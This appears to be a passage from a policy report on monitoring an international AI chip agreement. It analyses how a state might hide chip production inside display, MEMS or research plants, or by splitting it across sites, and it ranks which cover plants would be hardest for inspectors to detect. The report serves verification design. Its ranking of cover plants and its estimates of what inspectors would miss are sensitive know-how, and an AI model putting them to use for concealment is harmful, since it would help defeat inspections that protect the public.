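An idle display plant should need little power and few chemicals. If it drew 10 megawatts, took in nitrogen and acids and employed 350 people, outsiders would want to know why. The state could claim that it was converting the plant. In a real conversion, trucks take old machines away and bring new ones in for months, so the small line's 450 truckloads of tools would look normal. But after a year or two, the plant would need a product to keep the claim believable.

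A working plant is better cover, but its owner has to give up some space and utilities. The owner of a large display plant could close one older line and keep the others running. A MEMS plant might have to give up most of its production, which its customers would notice.

According to EconoTimes' *AUO's Handover Date for Two Plants Sold to TSMC Remains Unset* (2026), workers at AUO's Taichung site expect one plant to stop in April 2027 and the other in September, because AUO first has to move production elsewhere and customers have to certify the replacement lines. A cover plant with commercial customers would probably have to let their engineers in too. Without those customers, it would have no obvious reason to keep running.

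The state could avoid this by buying the output itself. Military displays, X-ray sensors and MEMS for missile guidance sell in small numbers at high prices, and guards and locked rooms are normal at a defence plant. But such a plant would attract more attention from foreign intelligence services than a factory making television screens. China has subsidised its display industry for years, so a loss-making display plant there would not be suspicious in itself.

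Sharing a site with another business is normal. AUO sold three colour-filter plants to Micron and, TrendForce reports, leased one back to keep making display parts there. Both companies announced the arrangement, but because such sharing can be legitimate, an inspector could not treat chip equipment on a display site as proof of cheating.

Some display makers are selling their old plants, while others are keeping theirs to develop packaging on large rectangular panels (Kuo 2026, *Panel makers turn old fabs into AI-advanced packaging hubs*). AUO planned pilot lines for this work in the second half of 2026 and, according to TrendForce, expects meaningful revenue only after 2030. A similar line in a cover plant could therefore sell very little for years without looking odd.

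A packaging line would not need much capacity. LEDinside's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* gives TSMC's chosen panel size as 310 by 310 mm, with mass production due in the second half of 2028. One panel has room for 49 square base layers of the size an H100 needs, compared with about 27 on a round wafer. Ignoring losses, 100,000 processors a year would take 170 panels a month, which could be made from about 11 sheets of 5.5-generation glass. But inspectors who track AI chips would have good reason to visit any packaging line the plant declared.

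### What an inspector would see inside

A working display plant would explain the large building, cooling equipment and truck traffic that an analyst can see from outside. The differences are much easier to spot inside. Display plants move glass in cassettes that can be larger than a person, so a sealed carrier for 300 mm wafers would look out of place. Lithography rooms have yellow lighting because blue and ultraviolet light would expose the resist, and most solar plants have no use for such a room. Neither display nor solar plants need an immersion scanner, cylinders of tungsten hexafluoride or machines for polishing copper on wafers.

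Inspectors would find a MEMS plant harder to judge because it has a good reason to own silicon wafers, etchers, wafer bonders and perhaps implanters. They would have to know which tool models were too advanced for the declared product. An immersion scanner would still be hard to explain, because few MEMS need lines finer than half a micrometre.

The operator would not show visitors the hidden hall, so they would have to notice that it was missing from the tour. In a display plant, they might see a staff changing area with stricter rules than displays require, or large air ducts running into a blank wall. They could also compare the rooms with the floor plan, as they would at a declared chip fab. A hall of 5,000 m² would take up less than 2 percent of the floor space at the former Innolux plant in Tainan.

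A fairly small staff could visit all these plants. If a country had 300 of them and a team of four inspectors spent two days a year at each, the visits would take 2,400 working days, or about 12 full-time inspectors. Travel and reports might double that. It would be harder to persuade the state to open hundreds of factories that officially have nothing to do with AI, especially those that supply its armed forces.

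### Which plants would make the best cover

The ranking below assumes that the state builds a separate hall and that inspectors visit rarely. It is based more on judgment than on measurement, and the top two options are close for logic chips.

| Cover plant | Logic | Memory | Packaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display | 1st: ample space, water and power | 1st: room for two or three small lines | 2nd: proven conversions, but a known route into AI packaging |
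| MEMS | 2nd: similar tools and skills, but little spare capacity | 2nd: explains deep etching and stacking, but probably too small for several lines | 1st: already etches, thins and bonds silicon wafers |
| LED | 3rd: explains some lithography and toxic gases | 4th: too small, and ammonia threatens the resist | 3rd: explains small-scale bonding and dicing |
| Solar | 4th: offers space and power but no reason for lithography | 3rd: large enough, but needs a new cleanroom | 4th: no reason for fine wiring |

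If inspectors visited often, MEMS plants would become better cover than display plants for logic chip production, because more of what an inspector saw would have an innocent explanation. MEMS engineers could also help run the hidden line, whereas a display plant would have to bring in most of the line's specialists from the chip industry.

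## University cleanrooms, research institutes and pilot lines as cover

A display or MEMS plant that hides a chip line has to make and sell a product, but nobody expects a research laboratory to do so. Many laboratories already own etchers, deposition tools and lithography machines. With these, they could make anything from a few test devices a month to thousands of working AI processors.

### From shared cleanrooms to full pilot lines

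Many engineering universities run a shared cleanroom where students and visiting companies book machines by the hour. Cornell University's cleanroom has about 180 tools, more than the 150 in the small line. But its users mostly work on 100 mm wafers or pieces of them, and few need a complete chip.

National institutes are more likely to run their tools as a continuous process. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Defense, makes 90 nm chips on 200 mm wafers in its own cleanroom.

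A pilot line develops a process for mass production, so it needs the same machines for 300 mm wafers as a commercial fab. The Belgian research centre imec and the Albany NanoTech complex in New York State each have one. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state funding, had installed more than 200 tools for its 2 nm pilot line in Hokkaido by mid-2025. It plans to begin mass production in the same building in 2027.

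| | Cornell | Lincoln Laboratory | imec | Small line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanroom area | about 1,500 m² | about 1,700 m² | about 12,000 m² | about 5,000 m² |
| Tools | about 180 | perhaps 100 | several hundred | about 150 |
| Usual wafer size | 100 mm | 200 mm | 200 and 300 mm | 300 mm |
| Wafers per month | perhaps 100, few of them finished | a few hundred at most | perhaps 1,000, many of them part-processed | 1,000 |

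The monthly wafer counts are guesses, because research facilities rarely publish them, and so are the tool counts for Lincoln Laboratory and imec.

### How many AI chips each could make

A university can print finer lines than SMIC does. Many shared cleanrooms own an electron-beam writer, which draws the pattern directly into the resist and can make lines about 10 nm wide. The drawback is speed. Writing one layer takes a time

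T = D × A / I

where D is the electric charge the resist needs per unit of area, A is the area the beam has to fill and I is the beam's current. Suppose the resist needs 200 microcoulombs per cm², the pattern fills a quarter of an H100-sized die (2 cm²) and the current is 10 nanoamperes. One layer of one die then takes 11 hours. If 20 layers needed lines that fine, each processor would occupy the writer for more than nine days, and making 100,000 a year would take about 2,500 writers even if every chip worked. Mask makers use multi-beam writers that are much faster, but only a couple of companies build them.

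A line like Lincoln Laboratory's could make more chips, but they would be very outdated. Nvidia's largest 90 nm graphics chip, from 2006, had 681 million transistors on 484 mm², so matching the transistor count of one H100 would take about 117 of them. A 200 mm wafer holds 44 of these chips, of which 27 would work at 0.1 defects per cm². At 300 wafers a month, the line would make the equivalent of about 70 H100s a month, and each set of 117 chips would draw around 18 kilowatts. This overstates the line's output for AI, because the older chip lacks the H100's circuits for AI arithmetic.

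Such a line would matter only if the agreement's threshold were very low. A training run at the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ operations, would take 80 H100s a year. A 90 nm line could make chips with the same total number of transistors as those 80 H100s in about five weeks, but the state would then have to connect more than 9,000 chips and supply them with 1.4 megawatts.

A 300 mm pilot line could do far more, since it is physically much like the small line. If it set aside 300 wafers a month for a secret product, it could make 45,000 H100-class processors a year at 0.2 defects per cm². A process still under development usually has more defects than that. At 0.5 per cm², fewer than 2 percent of H100-sized dies would work, and the total would fall to about 3,900. The state could raise that to about 17,000 H100-equivalents a year from the same wafers by using pairs of smaller, 400 mm² dies,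 like those in Huawei's Ascend 950.

### Why research makes good cover

Much that would look suspicious in a 28 nm fab is normal in a research institute. A photo caption in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes a partly assembled EUV scanner at imec's headquarters in March 2026. A lithography research centre obviously needs such a machine, while a mature-node fab would have no plausible reason to have one.

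Recipes on research and pilot lines change from week to week, so an inspector has no standard process to compare with the logs. Output is low, and researchers cut up many of their wafers to examine them under a microscope, so a pilot line could record 300 missing wafers a month as failed experiments.

Secrecy is also routine. Rival chipmakers pay for work at the same institutes and expect them to keep their results secret from each other, while defence laboratories have classified projects and locked rooms. Some governments have even run their own fabs, as the US National Security Agency did.

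This kind of cover has a nuclear precedent. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### What gets in the way

A university's openness is its main weakness as cover. Hundreds of people use a shared cleanroom each year, including foreign students and engineers from small companies, and they can see who has booked which machine. Researchers also want to publish, so colleagues would wonder about a group that stopped writing papers while its machines ran every night. A closed defence institute avoids most of these problems, but it would be one of the first places a foreign intelligence service looked.

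The tools in a research cleanroom would make secret chip production difficult even if nobody noticed it. Researchers use the same tools for many materials, including metals such as gold that ruin transistors. They also use wafers of several sizes, and a tool set up for 100 mm wafers may need new parts before it can take larger ones.

A laboratory also tends to own only one machine of each type. If a process needs 60 different machines and each works 90 percent of the time, six are out of order on average at any moment. A production line cannot wait a week for a repair, as a doctoral student can. Pilot lines have less of this problem because their operators have to show that a process can run reliably, but their staff still interrupt production for experiments.

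Research lines therefore seem most useful to a cheater before production starts. A state could openly develop a 7 nm process and train its engineers at an institute, then copy the recipes to a hidden line that uses the same tool models. That would spare the secret site much of the trial and error, though yield would probably drop at first, as it often does when a process moves between buildings.

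### The secret EUV project in Shenzhen

The best-documented example of hidden chip research is a Chinese attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner. *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, by Potkin for Reuters, revealed it in December 2025. A team of former engineers from the Dutch company ASML had reverse-engineered its machines and completed a prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip.

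The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. The team tried to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, but failed and then built a much larger version to get more power. The optics are the weakest part because China cannot buy mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

The project hid the identities of its staff. One veteran ASML engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the engineers were building or even that they were there. Many recruits were recently retired, Chinese-born ASML employees, who had the knowledge but fewer professional ties to worry about. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with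 signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

Huawei coordinates a wider network of companies and institutes, with thousands of engineers. It keeps its teams apart so that few people know the full scope. Staff on chip projects often sleep at work during the week, and those with the most sensitive jobs have limited access to phones.

The project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed.

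The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project told Potkin that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, but the Chinese team already knows that the design works.

Potkin's account of the prototype rests mainly on two anonymous sources with knowledge of the project. Other sources confirmed parts of it, and public records provided background. A research group led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. One of the optics institutes involved had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. A careful reader of the patents and the advertisement would have known where to start asking, though neither revealed the prototype.

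### What had changed by late 2026

The machine had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, according to James, who treats the first exposure as one of the main signs of progress. Lin's group had a light source that converted 3.42 percent of its laser energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. A group in Harbin had reached about 100 watts with a different design, while ASML's production sources deliver around 600.

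In October, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex publicly showed an EUV light source, with a claimed 90 percent of its parts made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade. In September, Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged that China still relies on DUV while it develops EUV machines (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware*, 2026).

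However, a state could build a scanner that is viable for a hidden line well before it had one that a commercial fab would want to buy. ASML's newest standard EUV scanners expose about 220 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to the light source's power, a scanner with a 100-watt source would expose 37. A 5 nm process needs roughly 14 EUV exposures per wafer, so the small line's 1,000 wafers a month would occupy that scanner for about 380 hours, or half the month. Even with a 15-watt source, a scanner could handle nearly 290 wafers a month if it never stopped, which is close to the number needed for 100,000 H100-class processors a year at TSMC's early yields. These estimates assume optics as good as ASML's and a source that runs for weeks without failing, and China has shown neither.

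The whole machines ASML has sold are much easier to track. In June 2026, DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reported that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML that one of its EUV scanners might be operating in China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence for the claim. According to TechSpot, ASML circulated a document in Washington listing 314 EUV machines in use and 26 taken out of service, none of them in China. ASML also says it can automatically detect when a machine loses its connection or behaves abnormally. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview that the company knows where every machine is and how it is running, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！* (2026).

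An agreement that tracked only complete scanners would not have caught the Shenzhen prototype, which was built from parts and people's expertise. It would also miss the use of the same parts trade to keep ordinary scanners running. James reports that Chinese fabs have used third-party engineers and grey-market components to patch up older ASML machines in case the United States stops foreign companies from servicing them.

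The project is fairly strong evidence that a state can hide development. Thousands of people worked on the wider programme for about six years, and the prototype had been running for most of a year before the public heard of it, though foreign intelligence services may have known earlier. Rumours had reached Chinese media in March 2025, but James notes that they described trial production that year and mass production in 2026, which nobody ever confirmed. Anyone who believed them would have been badly wrong about what was in the laboratory.

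The Shenzhen prototype is much weaker evidence about whether a state could hide production. A prototype can stand idle for months without anyone missing its output. It needs no regular deliveries of resist and gases, no packaging line and no data centre to receive its chips. The Shenzhen team also had no inspectors to deceive, because building the machine broke no international agreement. At least two people talked even though no whistleblower programme was offering the engineers a reward or protection. A hidden small line would employ far fewer people than the whole EUV programme, but they would have to stay quiet for as long as it ran.

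Publicity may be a bigger weakness for research than for production. Jo's experts think China promotes its EUV prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are useless, and partly because state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. A secret laboratory is under the same pressure from its funders, even if it can show results only to them. The public claims are also unreliable. Ahn Jin-ho, one of the experts, says China announced a domestic DUV scanner several years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

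### An open line on a different technology

On 9 July 2026, the Shanghai start-up Yuanjiwei (AtomIC in English) unveiled a pilot line for two-dimensional semiconductors, which are materials one or a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulphide. Very short silicon transistors leak current because the gate, the electrode that switches them, controls only the silicon close to it. In a sheet a few atoms thick, all of the material is close to the gate.

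A Chinese start-up's pilot line for 2D chips uses 200 mm wafers and covers every stage from growing the material to finishing a chip, according to Jiang's *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (2026). The company hopes to make chips equivalent to 5 nm by 2029 without EUV. TechNews' *中新創啟用首條 2D 半導體試產線* (2026) reports that workers completed the line in January and that engineers then spent about six months adjusting the equipment and process. For now, the line is for engineering tests and small batches, according to Li's *China launches first 8-inch 2D chip line to bypass EUV limits* (2026).

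The company announced this line openly on social media, and it is far from being able to make AI processors. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, including AtomIC's chairman Bao Wenzhong, reported a two-dimensional processor with 5,900 transistors, while an H100 has about 13 million times as many.

It matters to an agreement because inspectors looking for 300 mm wafers and immersion scanners would ignore it. If the technology worked as well as the company hopes, an AI chip line could use 200 mm wafers and a different set of tools from the small line. That seems unlikely before the 2030s, but an agreement meant to last for decades would need a way to add new technologies to its list.

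### Where to set the threshold for research lines

Nuclear safeguards offer a model for exempting small facilities. States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol" that suspends most IAEA inspections. The agency tightened the terms in 2005 because it could not check under the original version whether a state still qualified.

An AI agreement could exempt research lines below a certain output, but the limit for 300 mm pilot lines would have to be very low. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of a group of just 16 H100-equivalents, and a good 5 nm process makes 28 of these per wafer. Even a poor process that made five per wafer would produce 600 a year from ten wafers a month. The limit would also be hard for inspectors to check, because a line that starts 100 wafers a month may have machines that could process 1,000.

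A threshold based on tools looks more practical. Any site with an immersion or EUV scanner, or a multi-beam writer that can expose wafers, would count as a fab whatever its output. Probably no more than a few dozen research sites worldwide own such a tool, and nearly all university cleanrooms would be exempt. The rule would have to cover prototypes as well as commercial machines. James reports that SMIC, for instance, has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner codenamed Mount Everest since September 2025.

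At the sites above the threshold, inspectors could look for repetition. Mass-producing an AI chip means using the same 100 or so masks month after month, on hundreds of wafers each time. Development work changes masks and settings frequently and leaves many wafers unfinished. The operator could falsify the logs, as at any fab, but would find it harder to explain a large store of identical finished wafers.

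A much lower threshold, such as any site that can print lines below 100 nm, would cover every laboratory with an electron-beam writer. If there were 1,000 of these and a team of four spent one day a year at each, the visits would take about 20 full-time inspectors. Most of the burden would fall on the laboratories. An American network of shared university facilities had 16 sites and about 13,000 users a year, working on things like medical sensors, lasers and quantum devices. Recording every wafer would slow all of these users down, and some universities might exclude foreign students to avoid trouble. The extra monitoring would cover machines that need nine days to write one processor, so it seems unjustified unless the limit on training runs becomes so low that 90 nm chips matter.

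The draft treaty's limits on chipmaking research would cover much of the work on the large pilot lines at imec, Albany and Rapidus. These sites could switch to sensors, optical chips or power electronics, but if they kept their scanners, they would still have the equipment of a small production line and a good reason to run it at low output. An agreement that ended their research would therefore also have to remove or seal the scanners.

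## Splitting chipmaking across several sites

A pilot line, like any other fab, keeps its machines together, so an expert who saw them all together could work out their purpose. A state could instead split the process among several buildings, none of which would look like an AI chip fab. The cost depends mostly on how often each half-finished wafer has to move between buildings.

### Divisions the industry already makes

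Chipmakers routinely send out the work that comes before and after the wafer line. A mask shop makes a chip's full set of masks, which fits in one van and can be used for thousands of wafers. Finished wafers also withstand transport well because the fab's last step covers the wiring with a hard protective layer. The small line's monthly output fills 40 carriers, so a van could take it to a testing or packaging plant in one or two trips.

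Memory makers also split production across sites. According to TrendForce, the Korean company SK hynix makes memory wafers in the Chinese cities of Wuxi and Dalian and has a hub for packaging and other back-end work in Chongqing. SK hynix's chief executive has promised the first "Made in USA" HBM from a plant in Indiana, but production will start in Korea, as Moon (2026) explains in *Why SK hynix’s ‘Made in USA’ HBM starts in Korea*.

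A secret project would almost certainly use these divisions, since they add only a trip or two per wafer. But they would not make the processor fab smaller, because the small line's 150 tools already exclude packaging and memory.

### Transistors in one fab, wiring in another

The best place to divide the work inside a fab is between making the transistors and adding the wiring above them. Engineers call this split manufacturing. Most research on it has aimed to let chip designers use a foreign fab without trusting it, rather than to hide one. The foreign fab makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest wires, and a trusted fab adds the rest, so the foreign fab never has the whole design. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) explains that the upper wiring is much easier to make than the transistors, and that the only change to the supply chain is the need to prepare and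 ship part-finished wafers.

Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities proposed split manufacturing to the American defence research agency DARPA around 2006, according to Perez and Pagliarini (2020) in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, later set up its Trusted Integrated Chips programme to develop and demonstrate the technique. In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, Polla (2011) presented a plan to go from 130 nm to 22 nm in about four years. The first fab would use 15 to 25 masks and the second one to eight.

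The published results are mixed. Perez and Pagliarini cite demonstrations with almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5 percent. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) mentions a 130 nm process split between IBM and GlobalFoundries, and a 28 nm process that Samsung split between Austin and South Korea. The Samsung case is closer to how a secret programme would work, because one owner controlled both sites.

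Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Failure Analysis and Process Verification of High Density Copper ICs*, describe a chip made in two fabs and tested at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The first fab made the transistors and four wiring layers, and the second added four more layers. At first, every chip on every wafer failed. Chips near the centre of the wafer had broken connections because the second fab's process broke through a thin film and oxidised the copper underneath.

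The handover caused short circuits in chips near the wafer's edge. The first fab had shipped the wafers under a protective film only 35 nm thick. The second fab placed them face down on a vacuum chuck, which damaged the film and exposed the copper. The fabs switched to a three-layer film 470 nm thick and a holder that touched only the rim. These and other changes fixed the broken connections, but the engineers were still working on the short circuits when they wrote the paper.

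The second fab also has to land its vertical connections, or vias, on the first fab's wires. Perez and Pagliarini give the basic rule as

W ≥ V + 2E

where W is the width of the narrowest wire in the first fab's top layer, V is the width of the second fab's narrowest via and E is the margin it needs on each side. A second fab with 90 nm vias and 10 nm margins would need wires at least 110 nm wide. The finest wires on SMIC's N+3 chips repeat every 32.5 nm, so the first fab would have to build several more layers, with wider and wider wires, before it could hand the wafer over. Polla likewise warned that the first wiring layers need the same level of fab as the transistors.

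For a 7 nm processor with around 15 wiring layers, the first fab might keep 60 of the 80 or so lithography steps and most of the 150 tools. The second would need no immersion scanners or implanters, so it could be a declared mature-node fab that secretly finishes some wafers from the first. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the split would make the hidden site only a little smaller.

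A working group of American defence and chip companies was pessimistic about the technique. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) lists mask alignment and material compatibility as unsolved problems, and argues that each pair of fabs in effect needs a new process. The group also doubted that rival companies would share their secrets. A state could order its own fabs to cooperate, but they would still have to develop the joint process and would probably lose whole batches while doing so.

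### Companies that link their fabs

Infineon, a German maker of power chips, runs its 300 mm fabs in Dresden and in Villach, Austria, as one "virtual fab". In *300 Millimeter is Coming Home* (Higgelke, 2022), Thomas Reisinger of Infineon Austria said that both sites use the same standardised methods, so the company can move a product from one to the other or make it at both. The link also speeds up the approval of processes at Infineon's newest Dresden fab, according to PCIM's *Infineon opens the world's largest fab for power semiconductors and analog/mixed-signal technologies*. Some products at Villach take up to 1,200 steps (Infineon's *Lead fab for innovative semiconductors*), but Reisinger described dividing production volumes between the sites, not moving half-finished wafers between them.

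SK hynix has planned something closer to a real split. Its Wuxi fab cannot import EUV scanners, which the company's newer memory process needs. DiskMFR's *Tech Giants’ New Tactic*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes a plan to start the wafers in Wuxi, send them to Icheon in South Korea for the EUV step and return them to Wuxi to finish. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) puts the fab's capacity at 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, with about 90 percent now on the new process. The conversion took two years, according to SemiWiki (2026). If the company kept to the plan, around 165,000 wafers a month travel to Icheon and back. The evidence for the plan is thin, but one round trip per wafer seems manageable. Constant movement back and forth is normal only between neighbouring buildings, such as the two that SMIC joined with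 a wafer bridge.

A state could also divide the design instead of the wafer. NDIA describes splitting one large chip into several smaller ones, which different fabs make and a packaging plant joins. The group expects higher development costs and some loss of performance. For a secret project, this looks better than split manufacturing because each wafer stays in one fab until it is finished.

### Separating lithography from etching

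A finer division would put each type of machine at its own site. Suppose a chip needs 60 lithography passes, which is fewer than a 7 nm process uses. One site deposits films, a second does the lithography and a third does the etching and cleaning. The wafer then makes three trips per pass, from deposition to lithography, on to etching and back to deposition, or 180 trips in all. If each trip ruins a fraction f of the wafers, the share that survives n trips is

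(1 − f)ⁿ

| Division | Trips per wafer | Added time at 4 hours a trip | Added time at 12 hours a trip | Wafers left if each trip ruins 0.1% | Wafers left if each trip ruins 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging elsewhere | 1 | 4 hours | 12 hours | 99.9% | 99% |
| Wiring at a second site, packaging at a third | 2 | 8 hours | 1 day | 99.8% | 98% |
| Lithography apart from everything else | 120 | 20 days | 60 days | 89% | 30% |
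| Deposition, lithography and etching at three sites | 180 | 30 days | 90 days | 84% | 16% |

Four hours a trip is optimistic, since staff have to pack the carriers, drive them to the next site, wash the outer wrapping and check the wafers. At 12 hours a trip, the three-month process would take six months.

Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, separates line yield, which falls when mishandling or a wrong process step ruins whole wafers, from die yield, the share of good chips on the wafers that survive. Overall yield is the product of the two. A small line that starts 1,000 wafers a month and gets 12.6 working processors from each would make 12,600 a month if every wafer survived, but only about 2,100 if 16 percent did. To keep 95 percent of its wafers over 180 trips between sites, the state could ruin no more than about one in 3,500 per trip.

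Dust could do more harm than dropped carriers. If each trip added 0.001 fatal defects per cm², which is less than one per wafer, 180 trips would raise the defect density from 0.2 to 0.38 per cm² and cut the yield of H100-sized dies from 20 percent to under 5 percent.

The traffic would be conspicuous too. If 40 wafer carriers started each month and each made 180 trips between sites, the sites would exchange 240 carriers a day, or 80 on each of the three routes. Sending one van every four hours on each route would mean 18 runs a day, whereas the small line on a single site needs 6 to 10 deliveries a week.

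### How long a wafer can wait

Many steps also have a queue time, the longest a wafer may wait before the next step. After an acid clean, for example, bare silicon starts to react with oxygen and moisture in the air, forming an oxide. This eventually grows to about a nanometre, as thick as some of the insulating layers in a transistor, so the fab has to deposit the next film before much oxide forms. Polished copper corrodes until the fab covers it. Plasma etching leaves traces of fluorine or chlorine, which draw moisture from the air and attack metal or grow into particles.

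| Step just finished | Damage while waiting | Limit in cleanroom air | Limit in a nitrogen-purged carrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure of the resist | Stray ammonia spoils the pattern before the bake | Minutes | Little help, because the next machine is attached to the scanner |
| Acid clean of bare silicon | Oxide regrows | 2–4 hours | Up to about a day |
| Plasma etching | Residues corrode metal or form particles | A few hours | About a day |
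| Copper polishing | The copper corrodes | 12–24 hours | 2–3 days |

These limits are rough, and each fab sets its own, but they rule out separating the scanner from the machines that coat, bake and develop the resist. With a van every four hours, a freshly cleaned or etched wafer in an ordinary carrier could exceed its time limit while waiting in the loading bay. Hourly departures would help but would mean 72 runs a day. Most wafers could wait for the next van if they were in purged carriers.

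But purging works best while the carrier is connected to a nitrogen supply. Once staff unplug it, air leaks in past the seals and the plastic walls release moisture they have absorbed, so the carriers would need a gas supply on the road. The alternative is to cover the wafer with a protective film, as the fabs in the Sandia project did. This makes sense once or twice per wafer, but doing it 180 times would add hundreds of steps to deposit and remove the films.

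### Keeping the sites matched

Wafers moved between sites by van could pick up contamination on the way, so the receiving site would have to clean and inspect each batch, especially the backs of the wafers, where a particle can lift the wafer slightly and put the scanner out of focus. The site would also have to keep wafers that carry copper away from those that don't. Fabs in a single building do this with separate machines and marked carriers. With several sites, each has to follow the same rules, and one mistake could contaminate machines that the state cannot replace.

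Machines of the same model also differ slightly. Every scanner lens distorts the pattern in its own way, sometimes by a few nanometres, and a 7 nm process allows only about 3 nm of misalignment between critical layers. Fabs therefore often send a wafer back to the same scanner for its most demanding layers. Keeping all the lithography at one site avoids the problem. If one fab makes the transistors and another adds the wiring, the problem remains because the second fab prints on top of the first one's patterns, although the upper layers tolerate more misalignment.

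Distance also slows corrections. A fab measures wafers after etching and uses the results to adjust the scanner for later ones. If etching happened at another site and the results took a day to arrive, the small line would make about 2,000 more lithography passes in the meantime, some with the wrong setting. A fab can strip and reprint a bad resist pattern before etching the wafer, but it can't undo the etching.

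### Whether several sites are harder to find than one

Smaller sites have some advantages for secrecy. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller data centres employ fewer people and leave fewer traces in public records, and the same should be true of a site that housed only part of a fab. A site that only deposited films could pass for a coatings business. Its staff would also know less about the project, which was how the managers of China's EUV programme limited leaks.

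Splitting a production line across several sites doesn't make its most suspicious machines less suspicious. An inspector might find a building with two immersion scanners and no etchers even stranger than a complete line. Dividing the small line in three would also require more equipment, perhaps 190 tools instead of 150, because each site needs its own cleaning and measuring machines. It would require more than 350 staff as well, since each site needs guards, technicians and drivers.

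If each of n sites has an independent chance q of discovery over some period, the chance that someone finds at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each site has a 10 percent chance of being found, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic, the chance that at least one of three sites is found is 27 percent. To match a single fab with a 10 percent chance of being found, each of the three sites would need a chance of about 3.5 percent. Splitting a fab in three therefore lowers the chance of discovery only if each part is less than about a third as likely to be found as the whole.

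The risks of discovery are unlikely to be independent, because investigators who find one site can follow its vans, suppliers and staff to the others. The table keeps the 10 percent chance of discovery for each site and adds a chance that each discovered site exposes each of the others.

| Arrangement | At least one site found | All sites found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One site | 10% | 10% |
| Three sites, no links | 27% | 0.1% |
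| Three sites, each with a 50% chance of exposing each of the others | 27% | 14% |
| Three sites, any of which always exposes the others | 27% | 27% |

If each site does one part of the process, the first column matters most, because losing any site stops production. If each site is a complete small line, production stops only when investigators find them all. Complete lines also have fewer links, since no wafers pass between them, though they might still share a resist supplier or a team of scanner engineers. Even moderate links remove most of the benefit. With links at 50 percent, the state is more likely to lose all three sites than it would have been to lose one.

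Wartime governments dispersed factories mainly so that one air raid could not stop production. A state that is cheating on an agreement also has to worry about being discovered. If it builds several complete production lines, finding any one of them would be enough to prove the violation, even if the others kept running. Several lines therefore suit a state that expects to be caught eventually and wants to keep making chips afterwards, while a state that hopes never to be caught would do better with one.

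### Minimal fabs

If complete lines are better than fragments, the best would be one small enough to fit almost anywhere. Japan's "minimal fab" system, led by the national research institute AIST, is close to this. It uses wafers 12.5 mm across and machines about 30 cm wide and 1.4 metres tall. Sealed capsules carry the wafers one at a time, so the machines can stand in an ordinary room. A whole line could fit in a large office and run on a normal power supply.

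The system is limited by its resolution. Its standard lithography prints lines roughly 0.5 to 1 micrometre wide, at least six times as wide as those an immersion scanner prints in one exposure. Each wafer has an area of 123 mm², less than a sixth of the area of an H100 die. Processors of the mid-1990s, made at about 0.5 micrometres, had roughly 20,000 transistors per square millimetre. At that density, matching the transistor count of one H100 would take more than 30,000 of these wafers. A production line running continuously and finishing one wafer a minute would need about three weeks, and the resulting chips would run at less than a tenth of the H100's clock speed.

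Matching the transistor count of 100,000 H100s a year would therefore take over 6,000 such lines, and matching their performance would take far more because the chips would run at a slower clock speed. An electron-beam writer could draw much finer features on the same small wafers, but it would be as slow as the ones in university cleanrooms.

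## The Third Front and Soviet closed cities: what hidden electronics production achieved

During the Cold War, China and the Soviet Union both built electronics industries under heavy secrecy. China scattered factories through remote mountains to protect them from bombing, while the Soviet Union concentrated much of its chip research in a new town that foreigners could not visit. Neither government had to deceive inspectors, but their experience is probably the best evidence on how electronics plants cope when secrecy or distance cuts them off from suppliers, customers and other engineers.

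### The threat behind the Third Front

In April 1964, China's General Staff reported that most of the country's industry was in 14 large coastal cities, where an enemy could destroy it with air raids or nuclear weapons. According to *Mao's Third Front* (Meyskens, 2020), Mao Zedong responded in May by proposing a reserve industrial base deep in the interior, in case of war with the United States or the Soviet Union. Other leaders wanted to keep investing in farming and the coast, and gave the plan firm support only after the Gulf of Tonkin incident that August, when they feared that the war in Vietnam would spread to China.

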